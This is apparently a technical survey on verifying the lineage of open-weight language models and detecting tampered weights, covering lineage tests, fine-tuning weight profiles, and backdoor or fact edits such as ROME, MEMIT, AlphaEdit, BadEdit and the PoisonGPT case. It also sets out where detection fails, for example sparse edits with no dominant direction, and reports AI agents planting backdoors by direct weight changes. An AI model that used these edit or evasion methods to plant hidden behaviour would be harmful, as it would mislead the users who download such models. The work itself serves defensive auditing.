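Resolving disputes over a model's origin has usually depended on volunteers with the right skills. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, promoters marketed Reflection-70B in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, until users subtracted weights and found that the claims didn't hold up. Subtraction can show which base a model is closest to and how far training moved it, but checking whether a published benchmark score is genuine requires running the model.

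Bin Adil and Aamir wrote modelDNA so that anyone could repeat such checks. The tool reads a model's file headers and then downloads only selected ranges of bytes. For each matrix, it hashes a fixed seed together with the matrix's role and layer number, and uses the result to choose 32 runs of 16,384 consecutive weights. Because the positions don't depend on the weights, the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes.

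In a down projection with 58.7 million entries, the sample covers one weight in 112. That is enough to estimate a cosine, since the sampling error for unrelated matrices is about 0.0014. But the sample is poorly suited to detecting tampering, because an edit to a few weights would probably fall outside it.

The tool combines four signals: standard-deviation curves, norm and bias vectors, cosines of sampled weights, and singular values. A logistic formula turns them into a probability of descent. If the tool can't compute a signal, it substitutes the average value for unrelated models, so a missing signal doesn't count as a match. It reports a match when the probability is 0.90 or above and an unresolved result when it is between 0.50 and 0.90. It can also read GGUF files and estimate the proportions of a merge.

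The benchmark has eight candidate bases and 15 suspects from six model families. The publishers' documentation confirms each suspect's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir left two suspects out of the scoring because the tool wasn't designed to produce a verdict on them. One was a quantized copy in a format the tool can't unpack, and the other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The true parent ranked first for all 13 remaining suspects.

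The 13 true pairs scored at least 0.94, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66. Even 107 independent trials without a false positive would be compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%, and these trials weren't independent, because many pairs share models. The benchmark also excludes wrong parents from the right family, so it doesn't measure how often the tool would confuse Mistral-7B v0.1 with v0.3. That matters to anyone choosing which base weights to subtract. None of the tested models had been altered to hide its origin.

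### Which checkpoint came first

All of these scores are symmetric, so a high score between a suspect and its stated base could also mean that the base came from the suspect or that both came from a third model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine the direction by adding a third checkpoint from the same family, the witness. Starting from checkpoint A, they compute the cosine between the change that leads to B and the change that leads to the witness W:

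C(A; B, W) = cos(B − A, W − A)

They then do the same starting from B. The checkpoint with the lower score is the predicted parent.

Suppose a parent has the weights (0, 0) and its two fine-tunes have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Measured from the parent, the changes to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Measured from the first fine-tune, the change to the parent is (−1, 0) and the change to the other fine-tune is (−1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71 because both changes include undoing the first fine-tune's training. In real models, the average cosine was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from a fine-tune.

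Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. With one witness, it identified the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 76.9% for the better of two earlier methods. With every available witness, accuracy rose to 99.4%. The correct answers came from model cards and repository descriptions, so some may be wrong. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%.

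The method can fail when the child's update is much smaller than the witness's. If λ is the size of the child's update divided by the size of the witness's, and ρ is the cosine between the two updates, the prediction is right only when ρ is less than λ/2. A small malicious edit might be 1% as large as the witness's fine-tuning. The score from the edited model would then be about 0.01, and a ρ above 0.005 would reverse the answer. Updates from different training runs often have a cosine closer to zero than that, but the margin is small.

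### Distilled and backdoored models

Distillation trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs. If the new model starts from its own random weights, it shares no weights with its teacher, and every weight test should find the two unrelated. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored 0.002 even though distillation had made their predictions more like the teacher's. A negative result therefore refutes the claim that a model is a fine-tune, but it doesn't show that the model's maker worked independently.

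Comparing behavior doesn't reliably fill this gap. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that separately trained models with similar training data can behave more like each other than like their actual derivatives.

A backdoored fine-tune passes every lineage test because the tests are designed to ignore changes made during fine-tuning, including any an attacker added. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 224 large matrices in its blocks. If all have similar norms and an attacker changes one by 1%, the cosine similarity between the whole set and the base model's is about 0.9999998, which is closer to 1 than the 0.9998 of the harmless Nous-Hermes fine-tune.

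## How ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights, layer by layer

To find a hidden edit, a checker has to examine the weight changes that lineage tests ignore, and first needs to know what those changes look like in models that nobody has tampered with. Harmless training can alter nearly every stored weight or only 4% of them, and the change to a matrix can span hundreds of directions or just one.

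### Making a profile

A profile of a weight difference has one row of statistics for each matrix. The checker makes it in four steps:

1. Pair each tensor in the suspect with the tensor of the same name in the reference, and check that their shapes agree. If someone has reordered the hidden units, undo the reordering first.
2. Count the entries whose stored values differ.
3. Convert both tensors to 32-bit numbers, subtract, and compute the relative change.
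4. Compute the singular values of ΔW, and record the largest one and the effective rank.

The ordinary rank of ΔW counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so rounding errors alone can make a simple change look full-rank. The effective rank gives small singular values less weight. With pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), it is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4. Some papers use σ instead of σ² in this formula, which gives higher numbers, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

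### The noise floor

The largest singular value is hard to interpret without knowing what random changes of the same size would produce. If the entries of an m by n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, its largest singular value is close to

s(√m + √n)

To see why, we write the matrix as sG, where the entries of G are standard normal numbers. The largest singular value of G is the maximum of uᵀGv over all unit vectors u and v. We compare uᵀGv with a simpler random quantity, g·u + h·v, where g and h are independent vectors of m and n standard normal numbers.

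Let (u, v) and (u′, v′) be two choices of the unit vectors, with a = u·u′ and b = v·v′. The change in uᵀGv between them has variance 2 − 2ab, and the change in g·u + h·v has variance 4 − 2a − 2b. The second variance is never smaller, because it exceeds the first by 2(1 − a)(1 − b) and neither a nor b can be greater than 1. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality then implies that the expected maximum of g·u + h·v is at least as large as that of uᵀGv. The maximum of g·u + h·v occurs when u points along g and v along h, and equals ‖g‖ + ‖h‖, or about √m + √n. This is only an upper bound on the expected maximum of uᵀGv, but large random matrices come very close to it.

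The down projection has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so √m + √n is about 184. Multiplying this by s = 0.0002 gives about 0.04, the largest singular value in the earlier example of a 1% random change.

Dividing by the Frobenius norm, s√(mn), removes s and gives a floor of 1/√m + 1/√n, which depends only on the shape of the matrix and is 2.4% here. If ΔW has rank r, its largest singular value is at least 1/√r of its Frobenius norm. That is 100% for rank 1, at least 25% for rank 16 and at least 6% for rank 256, all well above the floor.

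A rank-one change can be small and still stand out from pure noise. According to random-matrix theory, its singular value only has to exceed s(mn)^¼, which is about 0.018 in this example, or a relative change of 0.011%. This is a best case for the checker, since real fine-tuning isn't random noise.

### What bfloat16 hides

The reference weights are already bfloat16 values, which are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02. If training moves a weight of that size by less than half that gap, about 0.00006, it rounds back to its old value when the publisher saves the model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold between 0.2% and 0.4% of a weight's size, so small weights change more easily than large ones.

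*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect during reinforcement learning on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient, so training was pushing them up or down, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

The learning rate in these runs was 0.000003. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves each weight by about the learning rate in one step, so a weight near 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small moves add up. If training ends before their total is large enough to change the bfloat16 value, the weight saved in a bfloat16 checkpoint is the same as it was before training.

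Rounding also distorts the changes it doesn't erase. For a weight near 0.02, a change of 0.00007 becomes 0.00012 in the saved file, while a change of 0.00005 is erased.

### Full supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. If the publisher leaves every weight free to change, nearly all of them do. In the three supervised fine-tunes that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined, between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights were unchanged.

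The change spreads over many directions, but not as many as noise. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and counted directions with the participation ratio, which is usually defined as

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

Like the effective rank, this measure equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It was typically about 385 directions for Qwen and 345 for Llama, compared with about 2,048 for random noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

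A participation ratio of 345 implies a largest singular value of at least 1/√345, or 5.4%, of the norm of ΔW, which is above the 3.1% noise floor for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An ordinary full fine-tune can therefore exceed the noise floor without any planted change, and flagging every matrix above the floor would raise many false alarms.

Studies differ on which layers change most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) computed the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer's attention matrices. In Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it found the largest changes in the top layers, nearest the output. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead counted changed entries in 7-billion-parameter models and found most of them in the middle layers, with substantial changes in the output head as well.

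Both findings could be right, because a layer can have many small changes or a few large ones. Zhao and colleagues' norms also aren't relative to the size of the original weights, so layers with larger weights may appear to change more. Profiles are therefore comparable only if they use the same statistic.

How much the weights change also depends on the type of matrix. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. In all three, the MLP weights changed substantially more on average than the attention weights. For norm gains, *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that further training only rescales each gain vector as a whole. It would be unusual for a few individual gains to change sharply while the rest did not.

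### LoRA

The change that LoRA makes to a matrix is the scaled product of its two thin matrices, B and A:

ΔW = (α/r) BA

If the original matrix is m × n, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank of ΔW therefore can't exceed r, which is often between 8 and 256. The publisher chooses the scale factor α. Matrices without an adapter stay exactly equal to the base model's.

The number of important directions can be much smaller than r. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on a test of logical inference. Full fine-tuning gave updates with an effective rank above 400. With LoRA at r = 768, the effective rank stayed below 50 when they fixed α at 8, but rose above 100 when they set α to 2r.

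LoRA often leaves a recognizable pattern in the fine-tuned matrix as well as in ΔW. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original. LoRA often produced an "intruder dimension", a new leading vector nearly at right angles to every original one. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced these vectors at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the ten leading vectors. Intruder dimensions don't always distinguish the two methods. LoRA at rank 2,048 produced none on a math dataset, and in models trained on code, the two methods gave similar counts when the comparison extended beyond the leading vectors.

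Xie and Alanwar compute a threshold for each matrix from its original singular values, and predict that an intruder dimension will appear once the largest singular value of the scaled LoRA update exceeds that threshold. In 82% of 9,840 tests, the predicted strength was within a factor of two of the observed strength. Updates from full fine-tuning were typically more than 100 times too weak to reach the threshold.

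Intruders are poor evidence of tampering, because the base model and the training settings strongly affect how many appear. With rank-256 adapters and the same training recipe, 91% of Mistral-7B's adapted matrices had an intruder, compared with 8–17% in Qwen and Llama and none in OLMo 2. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%. A planted change can also produce no intruders. When Xie and Alanwar aligned concentrated updates with the leading directions of the original matrix, none appeared, however strong the updates were.

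When a publisher merges an adapter into bfloat16 weights, ΔW no longer has rank r because the merged weights are rounded. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares a trained LoRA update with the change that remained in the released weights of a large model. The cosine similarity was 0.26 in the bfloat16 version and 0.12 in a 4-bit NVFP4 version. A cosine of 0.26 means only about 7% of the squared norm of the released change lies along the trained update.

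The LoRA structure may still be visible. Suppose a rank-16 update accounts for 7% of the squared norm of ΔW in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and the rest behaves like noise. The largest singular value would then be at least 6.5% of the norm of ΔW, about twice the noise floor. The checker should therefore look for a few singular values above a low background, rather than expect the others to be exactly zero.

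Rounding can also change which modules appear to have been trained. In the bfloat16 version of the same model, 52% of the squared change was in the input projections of its Mamba layers (an alternative to attention), 43% in the shared experts and 6% in attention. More than half of the change was in the last third of the model. In the NVFP4 version, the shared experts hadn't changed, because the update was too small to move any of their weights to another 4-bit value.

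### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The comparison included methods such as DPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning.

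The changed weights were spread about evenly over the layers and matrices, and ΔW had over 99% of the maximum rank in the four models tested. A change can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with no zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance is too loose for very small weights: one could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a test equivalent to comparing the stored bits, and found lower but still substantial shares of unchanged weights:

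| Model | Starting checkpoint | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Reinforcement | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement | 68.3% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement | 36.3% |
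| UloRL-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement | 91.7% |

The sparse change in Klear-Reasoner-8B is visible only when the model is compared with its direct parent. Comparing it with Qwen3-8B-Base instead would mostly show the dense change from supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about why these changes are sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the main reason is training on text close to what the model would already write, and they describe most of the parameters as effectively inert. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which suggests that rounding had hidden many small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky found dense gradients and reach a similar conclusion. They add that reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to stay stable, which keeps most updates below the rounding threshold. The evidence favors rounding as the explanation,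 though the training text may still affect how far the weights move.

Rounding probably also explains why norm gains hardly changed in Mukherjee and colleagues' checkpoints. A gain just below 1 has to move by about 0.002 before its bfloat16 value changes. At 0.000003 per step, that takes about 650 steps in one direction.

Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the matrices of one block, 55–60% of the positions that changed in either of two runs changed in both, versus 37–47% expected by chance. A checker who has other fine-tunes of the same base could measure this overlap to see whether a sparse change follows the usual pattern.

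### Continued pretraining and new tokens

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction in ordinary text, often for billions of tokens. Tang and colleagues note that long training can greatly change the features that weight-based lineage tests rely on. CodeLlama's low similarity to LLaMA-2 is an example. When all weights are trainable, the change is probably dense, with a large relative change in most matrices. This profile would be surprising in a model that its publisher describes as a brief fine-tune on a few thousand examples. But long training doesn't always produce a high-rank change. Shuttleworth and colleagues list rank-16 LoRA models trained on 20 billion tokens of code or math.

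Some publishers also add tokens to the vocabulary, for example to handle another language more efficiently. Each new token adds a row to the input embedding and the output head, so these two matrices no longer have the same shape as in the base model. The checker can still compare the rows for tokens that both models share, but has to match them by token rather than row number, because the new tokenizer may order them differently. The new rows have no counterpart in the base model, so subtraction can't test them.

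Even when fine-tuning adds no new tokens, it can affect the input embedding and output head differently. If they are separate matrices, only the input rows of tokens that occur in the training data receive gradients, so most input rows may be unchanged after a small fine-tune. The output head can change in every row, because training adjusts the probability of every token.

### Judging a suspect's profile

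A change confined to a few layers isn't suspicious by itself. Zhao and colleagues propose training only the middle layers, and report 37.5% accuracy on grade-school math problems, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. A model trained this way would match the base exactly in all its other layers.

Harmless training can also produce a low-rank change. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments on the inference test, a rank-one adapter reached 86.8% accuracy, close to the 87.5% from full fine-tuning. In a merged 32-bit checkpoint, each adapted matrix would then have a rank-one ΔW, as it would if someone had edited the matrix directly to change one fact. Sparse changes can result from reinforcement learning or a low learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues also found them after supervised fine-tuning on selected answers the model had written.

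Even a dominant direction may reflect a publisher's ordinary priorities. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) examined the leading singular vectors of ΔW in popular instruction-tuned models and traced some to marketing strategies and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

A contradiction between the profile and the publisher's description is more informative. If a model card describes a rank-16 adapter but one matrix has a large change spread over 300 directions, the description is probably wrong. The checker then knows which matrix to examine first, though the mismatch doesn't prove malice, since publishers often document their models poorly.

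A model's weight difference from its base (ΔW) is best compared with those of several harmless fine-tunes of the same base. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took two unrelated clean fine-tunes and, for each, ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acted on them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so much of what looks distinctive in one ΔW may be common to every fine-tune of that base. The overall size of the change also varies with the training recipe. Khilar's detector at first falsely flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled each ΔW to the median norm of the clean fine-tunes, the detector flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor.

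## Rank-one and sparse traces of locate-then-edit changes

Locate-then-edit methods compute the weight change ΔW from a formula, so a checker can predict which matrices will change and the maximum rank of each change. The simplest, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), adds one outer product to one matrix. In fine-tuning, by contrast, nobody decides in advance what form the weight changes will take.

### The key-value view and ROME's update

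*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats an MLP's down projection W as a memory that stores values under keys. The key k is the vector of hidden-unit activations, and the value is Wk, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. For example, when GPT-2 XL processes "Space Needle", the hidden units form a pattern specific to that tower, and the down projection maps this pattern to a vector encoding facts about the tower, such as its location in Seattle.

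Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, which often stopped the model from recalling the fact, and then restoring one internal state at a time. The MLPs of the middle layers had the largest effect at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring an MLP contribution there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

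An edit then takes three steps:

1. Compute the key k by averaging the hidden-unit activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short texts that end with the subject.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. This step doesn't change any weights.
3. Change W so that it maps k to v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

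The third step determines the form of ΔW. Let the columns of K be the keys already in use, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is already the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimizes ‖WK − V‖. Setting the gradient to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ has to minimize the same error under the constraint W′k = v. At a constrained minimum, the gradient can be any combination of the constraint's own gradients. Each of these is a column vector times kᵀ, because the constraint involves W′ only through W′k. So for some column vector a,

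(W′K − V)Kᵀ = akᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

ΔW C = akᵀ, and therefore ΔW = a(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

This is the outer product of one column vector and one row vector, whatever a is. The constraint then fixes a. For the key k, ΔW has to add the missing output e = v − Wk, so

ΔW = e(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes which hidden units are active in ordinary text, and how strongly. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. Its inverse steers the change away from units that many other inputs use. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the key k is (1, 1), and the missing output is (1, −2). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (−0.4, −1.6), which adds (1, −2) for the key. The first unit is the more active one in ordinary text. When it alone is active, with value 1, ΔW adds (0.2, −0.4).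 An update built from k without C would have rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1), and would add (0.5, −1) for the same input.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. The false answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of tests, down from 78.1% before editing.

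### A 2% change in one matrix

Suppose someone adds an edit with a norm of 3 to the down projection from the earlier examples, which has 58.7 million entries and a Frobenius norm of 153. The relative change is 3/153, or 2%, and a typical weight changes by 3/√58,720,256, or about 0.0004. That is about three bfloat16 steps for a weight near 0.02, so most of the edit survives when the file is saved. Rounding adds an error of roughly 0.00003 per weight. If these errors behave like random noise, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about 0.00003 × 184, or 0.006.

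| | ROME edit | Random change of the same norm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 2% | 2% |
| Typical change in one weight | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Largest singular value of ΔW | 3 | 0.07 |
| Second-largest singular value | About 0.006 | 0.07 |

Once the checker has subtracted the base, the edit is about 500 times as large as the next direction.

A merged rank-one adapter can produce the same singular values, as can refusal-direction removal, which projects one direction out of the weights so that a model stops refusing requests. But both usually change many matrices. If one down projection has a rank-one difference and every other tensor matches the base bit for bit, a direct edit is by far the most likely explanation. The edit could still be harmless, since people also use ROME to correct outdated facts.

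### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, used ROME in 2023 to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. To show how easily an altered model could spread, they then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but no notice that the model had been rigged to spread disinformation. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin had publicly called the model malicious.

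The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that evaluations can hardly detect such an edit and argued that users need cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. In this case, anyone could have checked more simply by subtracting the original weights, which EleutherAI had published.

ROME also works on newer models. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *EditRisk-Bench* that it succeeded 99.1% of the time on Llama 3 8B, 87.2% on Mistral 7B and 99.4% on Qwen2.5 7B. They say that malicious edits largely preserve general abilities, but in the same tests ROME scored only 41–50% on locality, which measures whether answers unrelated to the edit stay the same. These edits therefore seem to have had wider side effects than PoisonGPT's ToxiGen result suggests.

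### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main mathematical difference: ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the new pairs to the least-squares problem and accepts some error. In each edited matrix, MEMIT's change is

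ΔW = EKₙᵀ(C₀ + KₙKₙᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of Kₙ are the new keys, the columns of E are the missing outputs, and C₀ is a scaled version of ROME's C. For u facts, E has u columns, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed u. With one fact the formula reduces to

ΔW = e(C₀⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

which has the same two directions as a ROME edit of that matrix with the same key and missing output, but is slightly weaker.

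MEMIT also spreads the change over several consecutive layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It edits them in order, and at each one it divides the output still missing by the number of layers left. Layer 3 therefore supplies a sixth of the output, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 the rest. A single fact leaves six rank-one changes, each much smaller than a ROME edit.

These six changes should push the residual stream in similar directions, which would make the u vectors in their singular value decompositions nearly parallel. A checker can look for this alignment, but fine-tuning on a narrow task might also push neighboring layers in similar directions. After 10,000 edits, the upper limit on rank no longer helps, because a matrix with 4,096 rows can't have a rank above 4,096 anyway. The checker would still see that only a few adjacent down projections had changed.

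### AlphaEdit and BadEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to leave existing knowledge undisturbed by restricting the update to directions that existing keys hardly use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ (where K₀ holds those keys), and discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is above 0.01. The matrix P projects onto the remaining directions, which approximately form the null space of the existing keys. For a first edit with one fact, their formula simplifies to

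ΔW = e(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

An AlphaEdit change is still one outer product and differs from a MEMIT edit only in its row vector, so it is just as easy to see once a checker subtracts the base weights. To test for the null-space restriction, the checker can run ordinary text through the base model, collect the hidden-unit activations and multiply them by ΔW. For an AlphaEdit change the results should be close to zero, which would be unusual for a fine-tune meant to improve ordinary answers.

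A backdoor needs more than one key, because the hidden-unit pattern at a trigger depends on the surrounding text. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives one set of keys from 15 examples with the trigger and another from the same examples without it. It adds two MEMIT-style updates, one for the backdoor and one to preserve normal behavior on the task, and spreads the sum over a few consecutive MLP layers. If the program uses each example once, the change to each matrix has rank at most 30.

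| Method | Matrices changed | Highest possible rank in each |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | One down projection | 1 |
| MEMIT, u facts | Several consecutive down projections | u |
| AlphaEdit, u facts | Several down projections | u |
| BadEdit, 15 examples | A few consecutive down projections | 30 |

A rank of 30 is within the normal range for LoRA, so a BadEdit change could be mistaken for a small adapter trained on a few down projections. The change would not match a model card that describes full fine-tuning or an adapter on the attention matrices.

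### Looking for an edit without the base

If no trustworthy copy of the base is available, perhaps because the model's direct parent was never published, the checker can decompose only the edited matrix. The edit is harder to detect there because the matrix also contains what the model learned in training.

The example edit shows how much harder this is. A random matrix of the same shape, with entries of standard deviation s = 0.02, has a largest singular value of about 3.7. According to random-matrix theory, adding a rank-one edit of strength σ produces a singular value near

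√((σ² + s²m)(σ² + s²n)) / σ

if the edit is strong enough to stand out at all. With m = 4,096, n = 14,336 and σ = 3, this is about 4.2. The edit exceeds the background by about 13%, instead of a factor of 500. Real matrices are even less favorable, because training usually creates some large singular values of its own.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the leading rank-one piece of an edited matrix resembled the ROME update, using the highest cosine similarity between the rows of the two matrices. This averaged 0.98 in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the second piece was closer at 0.37. So the leading piece is nearly identical to the edit in GPT2-XL, whereas in Llama 3 the edit is mixed into several pieces.

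A second sign of editing also worked only in the older models. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows of a ROME update point the same way, so adding it makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. The average cosine similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold for one type of fact in GPT2-XL and more than 25-fold for another in GPT-J. In Llama 3, about half the rows of the update point each way, and the average similarity hardly changed.

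### Recovering the edited answer

Youssef and colleagues also tried to recover the new answer, such as "Gagarin", from the edited matrix. Their method, EditScope, receives neither the original matrix nor a list of facts that someone might have changed. It gives the model five meaningless new tokens as input, inserts an edited matrix, and trains the other weights of one layer until the model outputs the answer planted in that matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, they tested it on edits it hadn't seen:

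| Model | Right answer, familiar types of fact | Right answer, new types of fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

These results are for ROME. For r-ROME, a variant, accuracy on familiar types of fact was at least 88% in all four models.

EditScope's accuracy is impressive, but the test setting favors it. Youssef and colleagues made the 600 training matrices by editing the same clean model, so whoever trains EditScope needs that model, and anyone who has it can subtract its weights from the edited model's instead. The user also has to specify which matrix to examine. Because every test matrix contained an edit, the accuracy figures don't measure how often EditScope would produce a convincing answer from an unedited matrix.

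EditScope found the new answer in 91% of MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral 7B, but in only 2–3% of AlphaEdit edits. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the edited matrix. Subtracting the base weights would avoid this problem, because a single AlphaEdit change has rank one.

### Reversing an edit

If the edit lies in the leading pieces of the matrix, removing those pieces should undo it. Youssef and colleagues removed the k largest singular values from the edited matrix and checked whether the next token matched the original model's. They tested 310 ROME edits in each model:

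| Model | Original answer restored, k = 1 | Best result | Edited answer still given at k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94% (k = 11) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (k = 14) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% (k = 15) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% (k = 10) | 25% |

Removing the edited answer was easier than restoring the original one. In Llama 3, for instance, removing 15 pieces (k = 15) eliminated the edited answer in 94% of cases but restored the original answer in only 80%. Removing them didn't noticeably lower Llama 3's scores on six standard tasks, although the comparison was with the edited model rather than the original model.

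AlphaEdit changes were much harder to remove. The best result in Llama 3 was 64%, which required removing 2,162 of the 4,096 singular values from each edited matrix. A checker who has the base model can undo any of these edits completely by copying the original matrices back.

Youssef and colleagues propose the same operation as a test for whether someone has edited a matrix. They removed between 0 and 15 leading pieces, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time, and counted the different continuations per passage. The average was 1.37 for the original matrix and 2.46 for edited ones in GPT-J, and 1.36 and 1.84 in Llama 3. Edited matrices gave more continuations, as expected, but the paper sets no threshold and reports no false-alarm rate. A checker without the base model also wouldn't know the normal count for that matrix.

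### Classifiers that start from a list of facts

An earlier paper from the same group, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), tries to identify which facts in a given list have been edited. For each fact, a simple classifier uses the model's last hidden state and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next tokens. ROME and MEMIT tend to make a model unusually confident of the new answer, which makes their edits easier to detect. The hidden states for ROME edits, and to a lesser extent MEMIT edits, are also separate from those for unedited facts. This isn't true of edits by MEND and MALMEN, which train an auxiliary network to produce the weight changes.

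This approach doesn't require the base weights, because the user can train the classifier on edits made to another model derived from the same base. But the list has to include the altered fact, so catching PoisonGPT would have required a question about the moon landing.

### Very sparse edits

A direct edit doesn't have to follow any of these formulas and can take whatever form the editor chooses, including changes to a small number of individual weights. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents inspected the weights of models that process both images and text, then planted backdoors by making targeted changes without any training.

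Sparse changes may have no dominant singular value. Suppose someone changes 100 weights in the example matrix by 0.02 each, and no two share a row or column. Then ΔW has 100 equal singular values of 0.02, a norm of 0.2, and a relative change of 0.13%. A search for one large direction would miss this change, and the relative change is smaller than that of many harmless fine-tunes.

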